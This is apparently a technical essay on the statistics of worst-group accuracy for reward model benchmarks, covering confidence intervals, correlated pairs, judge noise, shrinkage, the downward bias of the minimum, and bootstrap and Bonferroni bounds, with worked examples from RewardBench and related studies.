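On MT Bench Easy, which has 28 pairs, the simple 95% interval around an observed accuracy of 90% runs from 79% to 101%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The bigger problem is that the interval's width depends on the observed accuracy, which is itself uncertain. A reward model with a true accuracy of 95% on this subset gets all 28 pairs right with probability $0.95^{28}\approx0.24$. When that happens, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%. For this model, the simple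 95% interval contains the true accuracy in only about 76% of tests.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error at the true accuracy. It consists of every $p$ that satisfies $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $z=1.96$ for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

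For 28 wins out of 28, the Wilson interval is 88% to 100%. For 25 out of 28, it is 73% to 96%, while the simple interval is 78% to 101%. In the example with a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. For 80 wins out of 160, the margins of the two intervals differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the choice of interval matters mostly for small subsets and very high or low scores.

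The top model in the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues got 106 of 160 items right on Precise Instruction Following, a score of 66.3%. The Wilson interval for this score is 59% to 73%, so a worst-group score printed to one decimal place is uncertain by about seven points either way.

Solving the simple formula for $n$ gives the number of items needed for a margin of $E$:

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

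At 50% accuracy, a margin of ±3 points requires about 1,070 items, and ±1 point requires about 9,600. Precise Instruction Following would have to be almost seven times its current size to reach ±3 points. If RM-Bench's domains are counted in prompts, RewardBench's Reasoning is the only one of the 14 domains in the three benchmarks described earlier with more than 1,070 independent items.

### Intervals in published results

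Some recent papers report these margins for each group. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested language models as judges on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. Unlike the benchmark, they gave no partial credit for ties, and 20.4% of the baseline judge's items ended in a tie. They calculated the margins with a bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random with repeats 2,000 times, recomputes the accuracy each time, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results. The table compares these margins for GPT-5.4, which scored each answer once, with those from the simple formula.

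| Domain | Items | Accuracy (%) | Reported margin (points) | Margin from the formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 76.4 | ±3.8 | ±3.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1 | ±4.1 | ±4.0 |
| Math | 183 | 61.2 | ±6.8 | ±7.1 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 159 | 34.0 | ±7.6 | ±7.4 |
| Safety | 441 | 87.3 | ±3.2 | ±3.1 |

The formula comes within 0.3 points of the bootstrap in every row, so the score and the number of items are enough to approximate the margin for any published group accuracy. The worst group has the widest interval because it has the fewest items. It is clearly the worst group, since its interval ends at about 42% and the interval for Math, the next lowest domain, starts at about 54%. But its true accuracy could be 27% or 41%.

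*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers in which the chosen answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected answer is competent but ignores them. Its three domains have 767, 989 and 1,074 pairs, which give Wilson margins of about ±3 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.7% on arts and entertainment (interval 63.3 to 70.0) and 67.2% on lifestyle (64.2 to 70.1). These intervals nearly coincide, so the data give a fairly precise worst-group accuracy of about 67% but do not show which domain is worst. A small reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, scored 48.6% on arts, and its interval of 45.0 to 52.1 includes the 50% expected from random guessing.

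The narrow intervals do not confirm the order of neighbouring models, although Ma and colleagues take them as confirmation that their ranking of six reward models is robust. On lifestyle, the 1B and 3B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 71.0% and 70.6%, and either could be better.

### Pairs that share a prompt

The standard error formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. This is plausible for Personalized RewardBench, where every pair comes from a different user, but not for a benchmark that builds several pairs from one prompt. If a reward model misinterprets a prompt, it will probably get several of that prompt's pairs wrong.

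Suppose there are $N$ prompts with $m$ pairs each, and the outcomes of two pairs from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The number of wins on one prompt then has a variance made up of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)=m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The standard error over all $Nm$ pairs is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

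The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the number of independent pairs that would carry the same information.

RM-Bench Chat has 129 prompts (the count that fits the benchmark's total of 1,327) with nine pairs each, which gives 1,161 pairs with a design effect of $1+8\rho$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) |
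|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,161 | ±2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 447 | ±4.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 232 | ±6.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 129 | ±8.6 |

If outcomes within a prompt are strongly correlated, the margin of error is two to three times what it would be for the same number of independent pairs. Writing more pairs per prompt helps little, because as the number of pairs per prompt $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent pairs approaches $N/\rho$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within a prompt. For example, 129 prompts with $\rho=0.5$ are equivalent to at most 258 independent pairs.

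The correlation depends on how the tester groups the pairs. RM-Bench's nine pairs for a prompt come from only six scores, one for each of three versions of the right answer and three versions of the wrong one. Within the Hard level, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style, a model will probably get all three pairs for a prompt right or all three wrong. Across all three levels, the correlation can be negative. A model that always favours the more elaborate answer gets every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong, so its average over the nine pairs barely changes from prompt to prompt. An error estimate based on the number of pairs would then be too large for the Chat score but still too small for the Hard score.

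To get the standard error without guessing $\rho$, a tester can average the outcomes for each prompt, take the standard deviation $s$ of the 129 averages and compute $s/\sqrt{129}$. A bootstrap that redraws whole prompts instead of pairs also works.

Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. In one test, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) measured the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems by race and gender, using 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. With about 41 snippets per speaker, even a correlation of 0.1 between snippets from the same speaker gives a design effect of about 5. Treating every snippet as independent gave a combined effect of race and gender beyond their separate effects, with p-values below 0.001. Averaging each speaker's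 snippets first made the intervals much wider. Race and gender still had separate effects, but there was no longer evidence of a combined one.

### Scores that change between runs

A reward model's score for the same text can also change when neither the model nor the text has changed. The maintainers of RewardBench investigated such a case in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, after a user ran one public reward model on one preference dataset at three batch sizes. Batch size is the number of texts processed at once and should not affect the scores, but the accuracies were 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480. This range of 5.1 points is larger than the sampling margin of about ±3.1 points for the test's 985 pairs.

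Several faults contributed. The user had chosen the wrong chat template, the markup that tells a model where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. The software also sometimes cut off the end of a long text, where these models read out the reward. After the maintainers turned off this truncation and changed the padding that brings texts to equal length, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 47.9% across five batch sizes with the wrong template, and from 45.2% to 46.1% across four batch sizes with the correct one. Part of the remaining variation probably comes from rounding in low-precision arithmetic. The maintainers conclude that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results.

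They also suggest that models with a wider gap between their scores for chosen and rejected answers are less sensitive to this noise, but their reruns give little support for that. A strong model with an average gap of 2.64 changed by 1.1 points between batch sizes, and an older one with a gap of 0.82 changed by 1.0.

The same noise affects accuracy more in a small subset. A one-point change on 985 pairs requires a net change of about ten pairs, but a single changed pair moves the score on MT Bench Easy by 3.6 points. When the two responses in a pair have nearly equal scores, noise can reverse which one scores higher. In an extreme case, the maintainers gave a model with faulty batch processing five identical copies of one text in a single batch, and the scores ranged from −2.74 to −1.98.

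Language models used as judges vary more, because they write out an assessment before the mark and the text usually differs from run to run. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test items. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the judge gets item $i$ right on a random run. The variance of a single outcome splits into two parts:

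$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The ordinary standard error therefore already covers both kinds of noise if the judge sees each item once and the random variation is independent between items. Running the judge $K$ times and averaging its accuracy reduces only the prediction part:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{K}\Big)}$$

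Suppose a judge always gets 30% of 160 items right, always gets another 30% wrong and is right half the time on the remaining 40%. Its expected accuracy is 50%, the data variance is 0.15 and the prediction variance is 0.10. The 95% margin of error is ±7.7 points with one run and ±6.2 with eight. More runs can't bring it below ±6.0, because they don't reduce the error from sampling only 160 items.

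Yue and colleagues ran each of the 60 Precise Instruction Following items three times and measured 45.0% accuracy. The margin of error is ±12.6 points if all the noise comes from the choice of items and ±7.3 if it all comes from the judge. The true margin must lie between the two. Treating the 180 outcomes as independent would give the lower figure.

Averaging a judge's marks before choosing a winner produces a different judge, unlike averaging the accuracy of several runs. When Lail and Markham averaged eight marks per answer, GPT-5.4 rose from 34.0% to 44.7% on Precise Instruction Following, at about five times the cost. The margin of error hardly changed, from ±7.6 to ±7.9. Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Averaging eight marks instead of using one raised the judge's overall accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which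 could not have happened if the eight marks had been identical.

Neither the formula nor a bootstrap over items covers errors that affect the whole run. A wrong chat template shifts the score the same way every time, so repeating the test will not reveal it. A cloud provider may also replace the model behind an interface without notice. Lail and Markham warn that their intervals, which come from one round of data collection, do not account for such changes.

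### Larger subsets

Adding items is the direct way to reduce sampling error. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) did this in *WILDS* for CivilComments, a benchmark in which a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The benchmark forms 16 groups by combining eight demographic identities that a comment may mention with the two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy among them. They tripled the original test set to 133,782 comments to make that figure more accurate.

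The smallest group, toxic comments that mention less common religions, has only 520 comments. A model with ordinary training got 57.4% of them right, with a margin of error of about ±4.3 points. A test set one third the size would have had about 173 such comments and a margin of error of ±7.4 points.

The extra test comments came from the original training data, which left less data for training. Koh and colleagues also merged small identities, for example combining Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist into one group. Merging reduces sampling error, but it can hide low accuracy on one of the merged identities. They left mental illness out of the evaluation because they had too little data to estimate accuracy on it. They judged that this group was unlikely to be the worst, because baseline accuracy on it seemed higher than on the others.

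Most of the work in enlarging a reward model benchmark is writing and checking new items. Adding about 900 items to Precise Instruction Following would bring its margin of error to ±3 points at 50% accuracy. This is a better use of effort than enlarging all the domains equally, because every leading model in the original results scored lowest in that domain. The new items would need new prompts, because the design effect would limit how much extra answers to the existing 160 could reduce the margin.

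A benchmark could also require a minimum size before a subset can count as the worst group, though a real failure in a smaller group would then go unreported. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, used a similar rule when checking 158 patient subgroups for disagreement between two models that predict death in intensive care. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest vulnerability score, 0.307, but were too few to count as a high-priority finding. All heart patients together scored 0.193, with an interval of 0.163 to 0.223, and were the only subgroup with both a clear difference and enough data.

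### Borrowing strength from other groups

A tester who cannot collect more items can use results from the other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest version is shrinkage, which moves each group's score toward the average of all groups:

$$\tilde p_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(\hat p_g-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups, and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error for group $g$. A large group has a small $\sigma_g$, so its estimate stays close to its observed score. A small group's estimate moves a long way toward $\mu$, especially if $\tau$ is small. The empirical Bayes method estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the observed scores.

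Structured regression makes the average more specific. Herlihy and colleagues describe each group by a list of features $\phi_g$ and fit a linear model to the observed scores by minimising

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{\sigma^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_g-\hat p_g\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome, pooled over all groups. Some features mark a single attribute, such as an age band, so groups with that attribute inform each other. One further feature marks each individual group, which lets the model reproduce any set of scores exactly. The penalty $\lambda$ controls how far it does so. At $\lambda=0$ the estimates are the raw scores, with no bias and high variance. At a very large $\lambda$ every group gets the same weighted average, with little variance and possibly a large bias. Cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and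 checks it on the rest, chooses a value in between.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the results on 73,988 admissions as the truth, drew test sets of 5,000 and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Over 20 draws and six performance measures, structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James–Stein shrinkage method all had much smaller average errors than the raw group scores. The gain was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Empirical Bayes was marginally better in larger groups.

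The confidence intervals improved less. Structured regression's 95% intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, and they were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw scores. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, this is equivalent to at most about 56% more data. A competing regression method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the truth too often. Ordinary intervals around shrunken estimates fail in the same way because they ignore the bias, so structured regression needs a special bootstrap procedure. Intervals for the raw scores of small groups need a pooled variance, because those that used a separate variance for each group contained the truth too rarely.

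These averages over all groups can mislead someone who cares about the worst one. Suppose a benchmark's subsets have an average accuracy of 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A reward model gets 20 of 28 pairs right on one subset, or 71.4%. At 85% accuracy, the standard error for 28 pairs is 6.7 points, so the weight on the subset's own score is $25/(25+45.5)\approx0.35$. Shrinking that score toward the average gives an estimate of 80.2%.

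Shrinkage helps a lot if the low score was bad luck. For a subset whose true accuracy is 85%, it cuts the typical error from 6.7 points to 2.4. But if the true accuracy is 71.4%, the shrunken estimate is nearly nine points too high on average, and its typical error is 9.3 points, compared with 8.5 for the raw score. Shrinkage therefore makes estimates more accurate for ordinary groups but less accurate for the outlier that a worst-group measure is meant to find. In the speech recognition data, structured regression likewise moved the estimate for Black male speakers, the group with the highest error rate, toward the average.

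Features limit this bias if they describe what makes a group hard. In the RM-Bench results of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, overall accuracy is 66.9%, the average for maths is 56.9% and the average for Hard pairs is 42.4%. Adding the separate effects of topic and style predicts $56.9+42.4-66.9=32.4\%$ for Hard maths pairs. This is much closer to the actual 21.4% than the overall average is, but still 11 points too high. With 529 maths prompts, the estimate would depend mostly on the observed score. In a group with 30 prompts, the prediction would count for much more, and the estimate would understate a failure specific to that combination of topic and style.

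## Why the lowest of several scores comes out too low

A single group's observed accuracy is right on average, because lucky and unlucky samples balance out. But taking the minimum tends to select groups with unlucky samples, so the lowest observed accuracy is too low on average.

### How large the bias is

The proof takes two lines. Whatever the test results, the lowest observed score is no higher than the score of any particular group $h$, and averaging over all the samples a tester could draw preserves the inequality:

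$$\min_g \hat p_g\le\hat p_h \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat p_g\big]\le\mathbb{E}[\hat p_h]=p_h$$

This holds for every $h$, including the group with the lowest true accuracy, so the expected lowest score is at most $p_{\min}$. The shortfall, called the minimum bias, is zero only if the worst group never scores above another group. The proof doesn't depend on group sizes or independence, so it also covers overlapping groups and pairs that share a prompt.

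For given standard errors, the bias is largest when all $G$ groups have the same true accuracy $p$. If each group has $n$ pairs, each observed accuracy is roughly $p$ plus the standard error times a standard normal variable, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g\hat p_g\big]\approx p-m_G\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $m_G$ is the expected maximum of $G$ independent standard normals. With a true accuracy of 80% and 100 pairs per group, the standard error is 4 points. For 5 groups $m_G$ is 1.163, and the expected lowest score is $80-4.65\approx75.3\%$. For 20 groups $m_G$ is 1.867, and the expected lowest score is 72.5%. (The exact binomial figure for 20 groups is about a quarter of a point lower, because the binomial distribution has a longer tail on the low side at 80%.)

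Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, give a similar formula with $\sqrt{2\ln G}$ in place of $m_G$. They present it as the expected minimum, but it overstates the drop. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,m_G}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_g Z_g}\big]\le\sum_g\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_g}\big]=G\,e^{t^2/2}$$

so $m_G\le \ln G/t+t/2$, and the choice $t=\sqrt{2\ln G}$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{2\ln G}$. Their term is therefore an upper bound on $m_G$, and a loose one for the numbers of groups that reward model benchmarks have. The table gives the expected lowest score when every group has a true accuracy of 80%.

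| Groups | $m_G$ | 100 pairs per group (%) | 400 pairs per group (%) | 100 pairs, with $\sqrt{2\ln G}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 68.8 |

The bias halves with four times as many pairs per group and roughly doubles with ten times as many groups. RewardBench's 23 subsets average 130 pairs each. If they were equal in size, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% on all of them would have an expected lowest score of about 85%. The smallest real subsets would lower the expected minimum further.

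The bias shrinks quickly once one group is clearly the worst. For two groups with equal true accuracies and standard errors of 4 points each, the expected lowest score is 2.3 points too low. The bias falls to 0.6 points if one group is truly 5 points better than the other, and to 0.1 points if it is 10 points better. The two lowest domain scores of the top model on RewardBench 2 are 11 points apart. With true accuracies that far apart, the bias would be well under 0.1 points, so the seven-point sampling margin on the worst domain matters far more.

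Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the opposite bias in simulated experiments that pick the better of two treatments. The winner's observed result is too high on average, and the excess was largest with few participants, noisy outcomes and nearly equal treatments. Selection may also explain why the random scorer's lowest accuracy across the test mixes in the CARD tests was 0.49, although its true accuracy on each was 0.50.

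### A better model with a lower expected score

The bias differs between reward models because it depends on how many groups have accuracy close to that of the worst group, so comparisons between models can be unfair.

| | True accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% on all five groups | 80% | 75.3% |
| Model B | 76% on one group, 95% on four | 76% | 76.0% |

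Each of model A's five groups has a fair chance of coming out lowest, so its lowest score has the full downward bias. Model B's weak group is 19 points below the others, about four standard errors of the difference, so it almost always has the lowest score and there is practically no bias. B's expected lowest score is therefore 0.7 points higher than A's, although the true accuracy of A's worst group is four points higher than that of B's. In a single test, B has the higher lowest score about half the time and A about 40% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

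A's expected lowest score passes B's, as it should, once each group has about 135 pairs, and at 400 pairs it is 77.7% against B's 76%. Many benchmark subsets have fewer than 135 pairs. With subsets that small, the measure favours a reward model with one clear weakness over a uniformly decent one, even though worst-group accuracy is supposed to expose that weakness.

### Why no correction removes the bias

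Adding the expected bias back does not fully correct the scores. If the tester assumes equal groups and adds about 5 points to each lowest score, A's estimate becomes roughly right, but B's rises to about 81% and stays ahead. A better formula can reduce the error, but none can remove it for every possible set of true accuracies.

The reason is that a tester sees only counts of wins. Let $T(k_1,\dots,k_G)$ be any estimate computed from them. Its expected value is the sum over all possible counts, each weighted by its binomial probability:

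$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_G}T(k_1,\dots,k_G)\prod_{g}\binom{n_g}{k_g}p_g^{k_g}(1-p_g)^{n_g-k_g}$$

For a fixed number of test pairs, the expected value of any estimator $T$ is a polynomial in the true accuracies. For $T$ to be unbiased, this polynomial would have to equal $\min_g p_g$ everywhere. If every accuracy except $p_1$ is fixed at 50%, the minimum equals $p_1$ until $p_1$ reaches 50%, then stays at 50%. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so no polynomial can equal the minimum. Therefore, no unbiased estimator of worst-group accuracy exists for any fixed number of test pairs, however large.

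Every correction therefore errs somewhere. Shrinkage, for instance, repairs A's estimate but overestimates a real outlier.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

The bootstrap needs no formula and works well for the accuracy of a single group, but it fails for the minimum accuracy across groups when groups are nearly tied.

Suppose model A gets 75, 78, 80, 82 and 85 pairs right out of 100 on its five groups, a typical result when the true accuracy on every group is 80%. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true accuracies, so it redraws data from groups that differ by up to 10 points. The redrawn minimum averages about 73.4%, which gives an estimated bias of 1.6 points, while the real bias is about 4.7 points. The middle 95% of the redrawn minimums runs from about 66% to 79%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

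More data does not help if the tie is exact. The standard errors shrink as the test grows, but the accidental gaps between the observed scores shrink at the same rate, so the bootstrap still treats those gaps as real differences. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, prove more generally that when estimates are approximately normal, the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution for a function of them if and only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The larger of two means, one of their examples, is not differentiable where the means are equal, and neither is the minimum.

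Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, ran into the same failure when they tested whether a model treats similar people alike. They suggest checking whether the bootstrap results form a bell curve, since a clear departure from one suggests that the bootstrap has failed. In the example above, the results are only mildly asymmetric, so a histogram would be only a weak sign of the problem.

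Fang and Santos repair the bootstrap by working out separately how the function behaves at a kink. In the version that Berman and colleagues evaluated, the tester compares the gap between two groups with a threshold that grows slowly with the sample size. If the gap is smaller, the groups count as tied and the bias estimate uses the noise in both. With 100 pairs per group, the threshold is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference. If the tester compares every group with the lowest one, all five of A's groups count as tied, and A's corrected estimate is about 79.6%. B's weak group is clearly separate, so B's estimate stays at 76%, and the two models are now in the right order.

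The threshold works poorly when groups differ by a moderate amount. If one group has a true accuracy of 74% and four have 80%, the expected lowest score is about 72.7%. A tester who treats all five as tied would add about 4.7 points and get roughly 77%, which is three points too high.

Another repair, the m-out-of-n bootstrap, draws fewer items than the original sample contains. Xue and colleagues use it, but Berman and colleagues found that it overcorrects when the redrawn samples are too small, and there is no established rule for choosing their size. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected estimate was best when the treatments differed greatly, and several corrections were better when the treatments were close. For confidence intervals, they propose a method that uses the tie check only to choose between two cut-offs for the same test statistic, so a wrong decision about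 a tie does less damage. With yes-or-no outcomes, the kind used to calculate preference accuracy, its intervals had close to their stated coverage, while some competing intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

### Measures of the gap between groups

Noise also inflates measures of how much groups differ. Model A has the same true accuracy on every group, but the expected gap between its highest and lowest observed scores is $2\times1.163\times4\approx9.3$ points.

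*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, their ratio and the variance across groups. In simulations that split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true disparity. With everything else equal, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if its accuracy varied by the same amount across both.

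For the variance, the overstatement has an exact formula. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard error for group $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_G)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_G)+\frac1G\sum_g\sigma_g^2$$

so the tester can subtract the average squared standard error. In the example with 75 to 85 wins, the observed variance is 14.5 squared points and the average squared standard error is 15.9. The corrected variance is below zero, which Lum and colleagues round up to zero. The scores therefore give no evidence that model A's groups differ at all. This correction is possible because the variance, unlike the minimum, is a polynomial in the accuracies.

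A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a further correction. The observed scores already contain sampling noise, and redrawing the items adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues subtract both. They tested 95% intervals on 100 groups with 5,000 observations in total, and the table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which the interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True performance | No correction (%) | One correction (%) | Two corrections (%) |
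|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (50 each) | 80% in every group | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| From 10 to 90 | 80% in every group | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal (50 each) | From 10% to 90% | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| From 10 to 90 | From 10% to 90% | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

One test used real census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between races and between age groups in the share of high earners the model identified. After the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero.

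The correction applies to the variance, not the minimum. It can show that A's groups probably have similar accuracy and B's do not, which is useful alongside the lowest score. But the variance can't replace that score, because it is zero for a reward model with 60% accuracy on every group and also for one with 95%. Lum and colleagues tested only the simplest bootstrap interval, which takes percentiles of the resampled results, and left other kinds for later work.

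### Averaging the lowest few scores

Because of the noise, Mussard and colleagues average the $M$ lowest group accuracies instead of taking only the lowest. They call this top-M worst-group accuracy. They built their image dataset by redrawing photographs in different artistic styles. Combining $K$ object classes with $K$ styles gives $K^2$ groups, so the number of groups grows quickly.

With a training method that cuts all groups to the same size, worst-group accuracy on their texture images averaged 54.3% with 4 groups, 33.3% with 16 and 4.3% with 64. The bias from taking the lowest score probably accounts for part of this fall. If each group had 17 test images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error would be 12 points, and the lowest of 64 scores would be about 28 points too low on average. But telling eight textures apart is also harder than telling two apart, and having more groups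 makes it more likely that one is truly difficult. On their bird images, worst-group accuracy was 84.2% with both 4 and 64 groups, so the number of groups alone can't explain the fall on the texture images.

They propose averaging the lowest three scores mainly for tuning models, and still report ordinary worst-group accuracy at the end. The average varies less from one test to the next, typically by 2.0 points for model A with five groups and 100 pairs in each, compared with 2.7 for the lowest score. It is also less biased, with an expected value of 77.8% against a true value of 80%. It is still biased downward because it is the lowest average over all possible sets of three groups, so the two-line proof applies to it as well.

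However, the average of the three lowest scores estimates a different quantity from worst-group accuracy. Model B's three lowest true accuracies are 76%, 95% and 95%. Their mean is 88.7%, which puts B far ahead of A and mostly hides B's one weak group. Three groups out of 64 are still a small, low-accuracy part of the data, but three of the five usable domains in RewardBench 2 are more than half, so the lowest score on its own is more informative there.

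### Intervals for the worst-group accuracy

A tester can report a range that contains the true worst-group accuracy with known probability, instead of a single biased number. The two ends of the range need different calculations.

For the lower end, we compute a one-sided lower limit $L_g$ for each group that is at or below $p_g$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and take the smallest, $L=\min_g L_g$. Let $w$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. Then $L\le L_w$, and $L_w\le p_w=p_{\min}$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so $L$ can be wrong only if the limit for group $w$ is wrong. Since $w$ does not depend on the data, we don't need a multiplicity correction (an allowance for making many tests at once), however many groups there are.

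The upper end is the smallest of the upper limits, $U=\min_g U_g$. If every $U_g$ is at least $p_g$, then every $U_g$ is at least $p_{\min}$, and so is $U$. But here an error in any group can make the bound too low. If each limit fails with probability $\alpha'$, the chance that at least one fails is at most $G\alpha'$, so the Bonferroni correction sets $\alpha'=\alpha/G$, which keeps that chance at or below $\alpha$. Without the correction, 95% upper limits give a bound that is too low in $1-0.95^5\approx23\%$ of tests with five tied groups and 64% with 20.

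A 95% interval for model A's worst-group accuracy allows each end a 2.5% chance of error. The lower end is the ordinary Wilson limit for the group with 75 wins, 65.7%. For the upper end, the 2.5% is split equally among the five groups. Each gets 0.5%, which replaces 1.96 with 2.58 in the Wilson formula and gives 84.4%. This interval contains the true 80%, unlike the bootstrap interval. If model B gets 76 pairs right on its weak group and 95 on each of the others, its interval is 66.8% to 85.2%. The two intervals almost coincide, so these tests can't show which model has the better worst group.

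Such intervals are wide. When groups are tied, the lower end is too high only if every group's lower limit is too high at once, so its confidence is far above the intended 97.5%. When one group is clearly the worst, the correction widens the interval only slightly. For the top model on RewardBench 2, the interval for worst-group accuracy over the five domains other than Ties is 59% to 75%, compared with 59% to 73% for Precise Instruction Following alone.

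Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose nearly the same two bounds as measures of fairness. Their "pessimist" presumes a model unfair until the data show that every group reaches some accuracy $c$. Their "optimist" presumes it fair until the data show that some group falls short. The highest $c$ that each would accept is

$$c_{\text{pess}}=\min_g\big(\hat p_g-1.64\,\mathrm{SE}_g\big)\qquad\qquad c_{\text{opt}}=\min_g\big(\hat p_g+1.64\,\mathrm{SE}_g\big)$$

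They don't account for multiple testing in either bound, though an appendix mentions the Bonferroni correction for groups with independent membership. By the proofs above, the pessimist's bound doesn't need the correction, but the optimist's does. Bonferroni is valid there even when groups overlap, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

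The other weakness is that they compute the standard error from the observed accuracy. They trained classifiers on 18 public datasets and grouped people by combinations of attributes such as age, sex and race. Four of the results show how much the bounds depend on tiny groups, with the size of the group that determines each figure in brackets.

| Dataset | Lowest accuracy (%) | Pessimist's bound (%) | Optimist's bound (%) |
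|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80.2 (4,256) | 69.0 (10) | 81.2 (4,256) |
| Credit default | 80.8 (2,771) | 69.7 (12) | 82.0 (2,771) |
| COMPAS reoffending | 94.4 (6) | 79.1 (6) | 99.4 (1,563) |
| NLSY | 66.7 (2) | −10.6 (1) | 88.5 (179) |

A lower limit of −10.6% is impossible, but a limit that is too high is more dangerous. If a group has only one example and the model gets it right, the estimated standard error is zero, as with a perfect score on MT Bench Easy. The group's lower limit is then 100%, so it has no influence on the pessimist's bound. The exact binomial limit is 5%, the lowest accuracy at which one success in one try still has a 5% chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) contains the same warning for comparisons between groups: in small groups with extreme rates, the estimated variance can be far too small, and tests then find differences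 that don't exist. The proofs above hold only if each group's limit is valid on its own, so small groups need exact binomial limits, or at least Wilson limits.

The smallest group limits how high a valid lower bound on worst-group accuracy can be. Even a perfect score on MT Bench Easy, the smallest of RewardBench's 23 subsets, has a Wilson lower limit of 88%, so the lower bound on any reward model's worst accuracy across the subsets cannot be higher than that.

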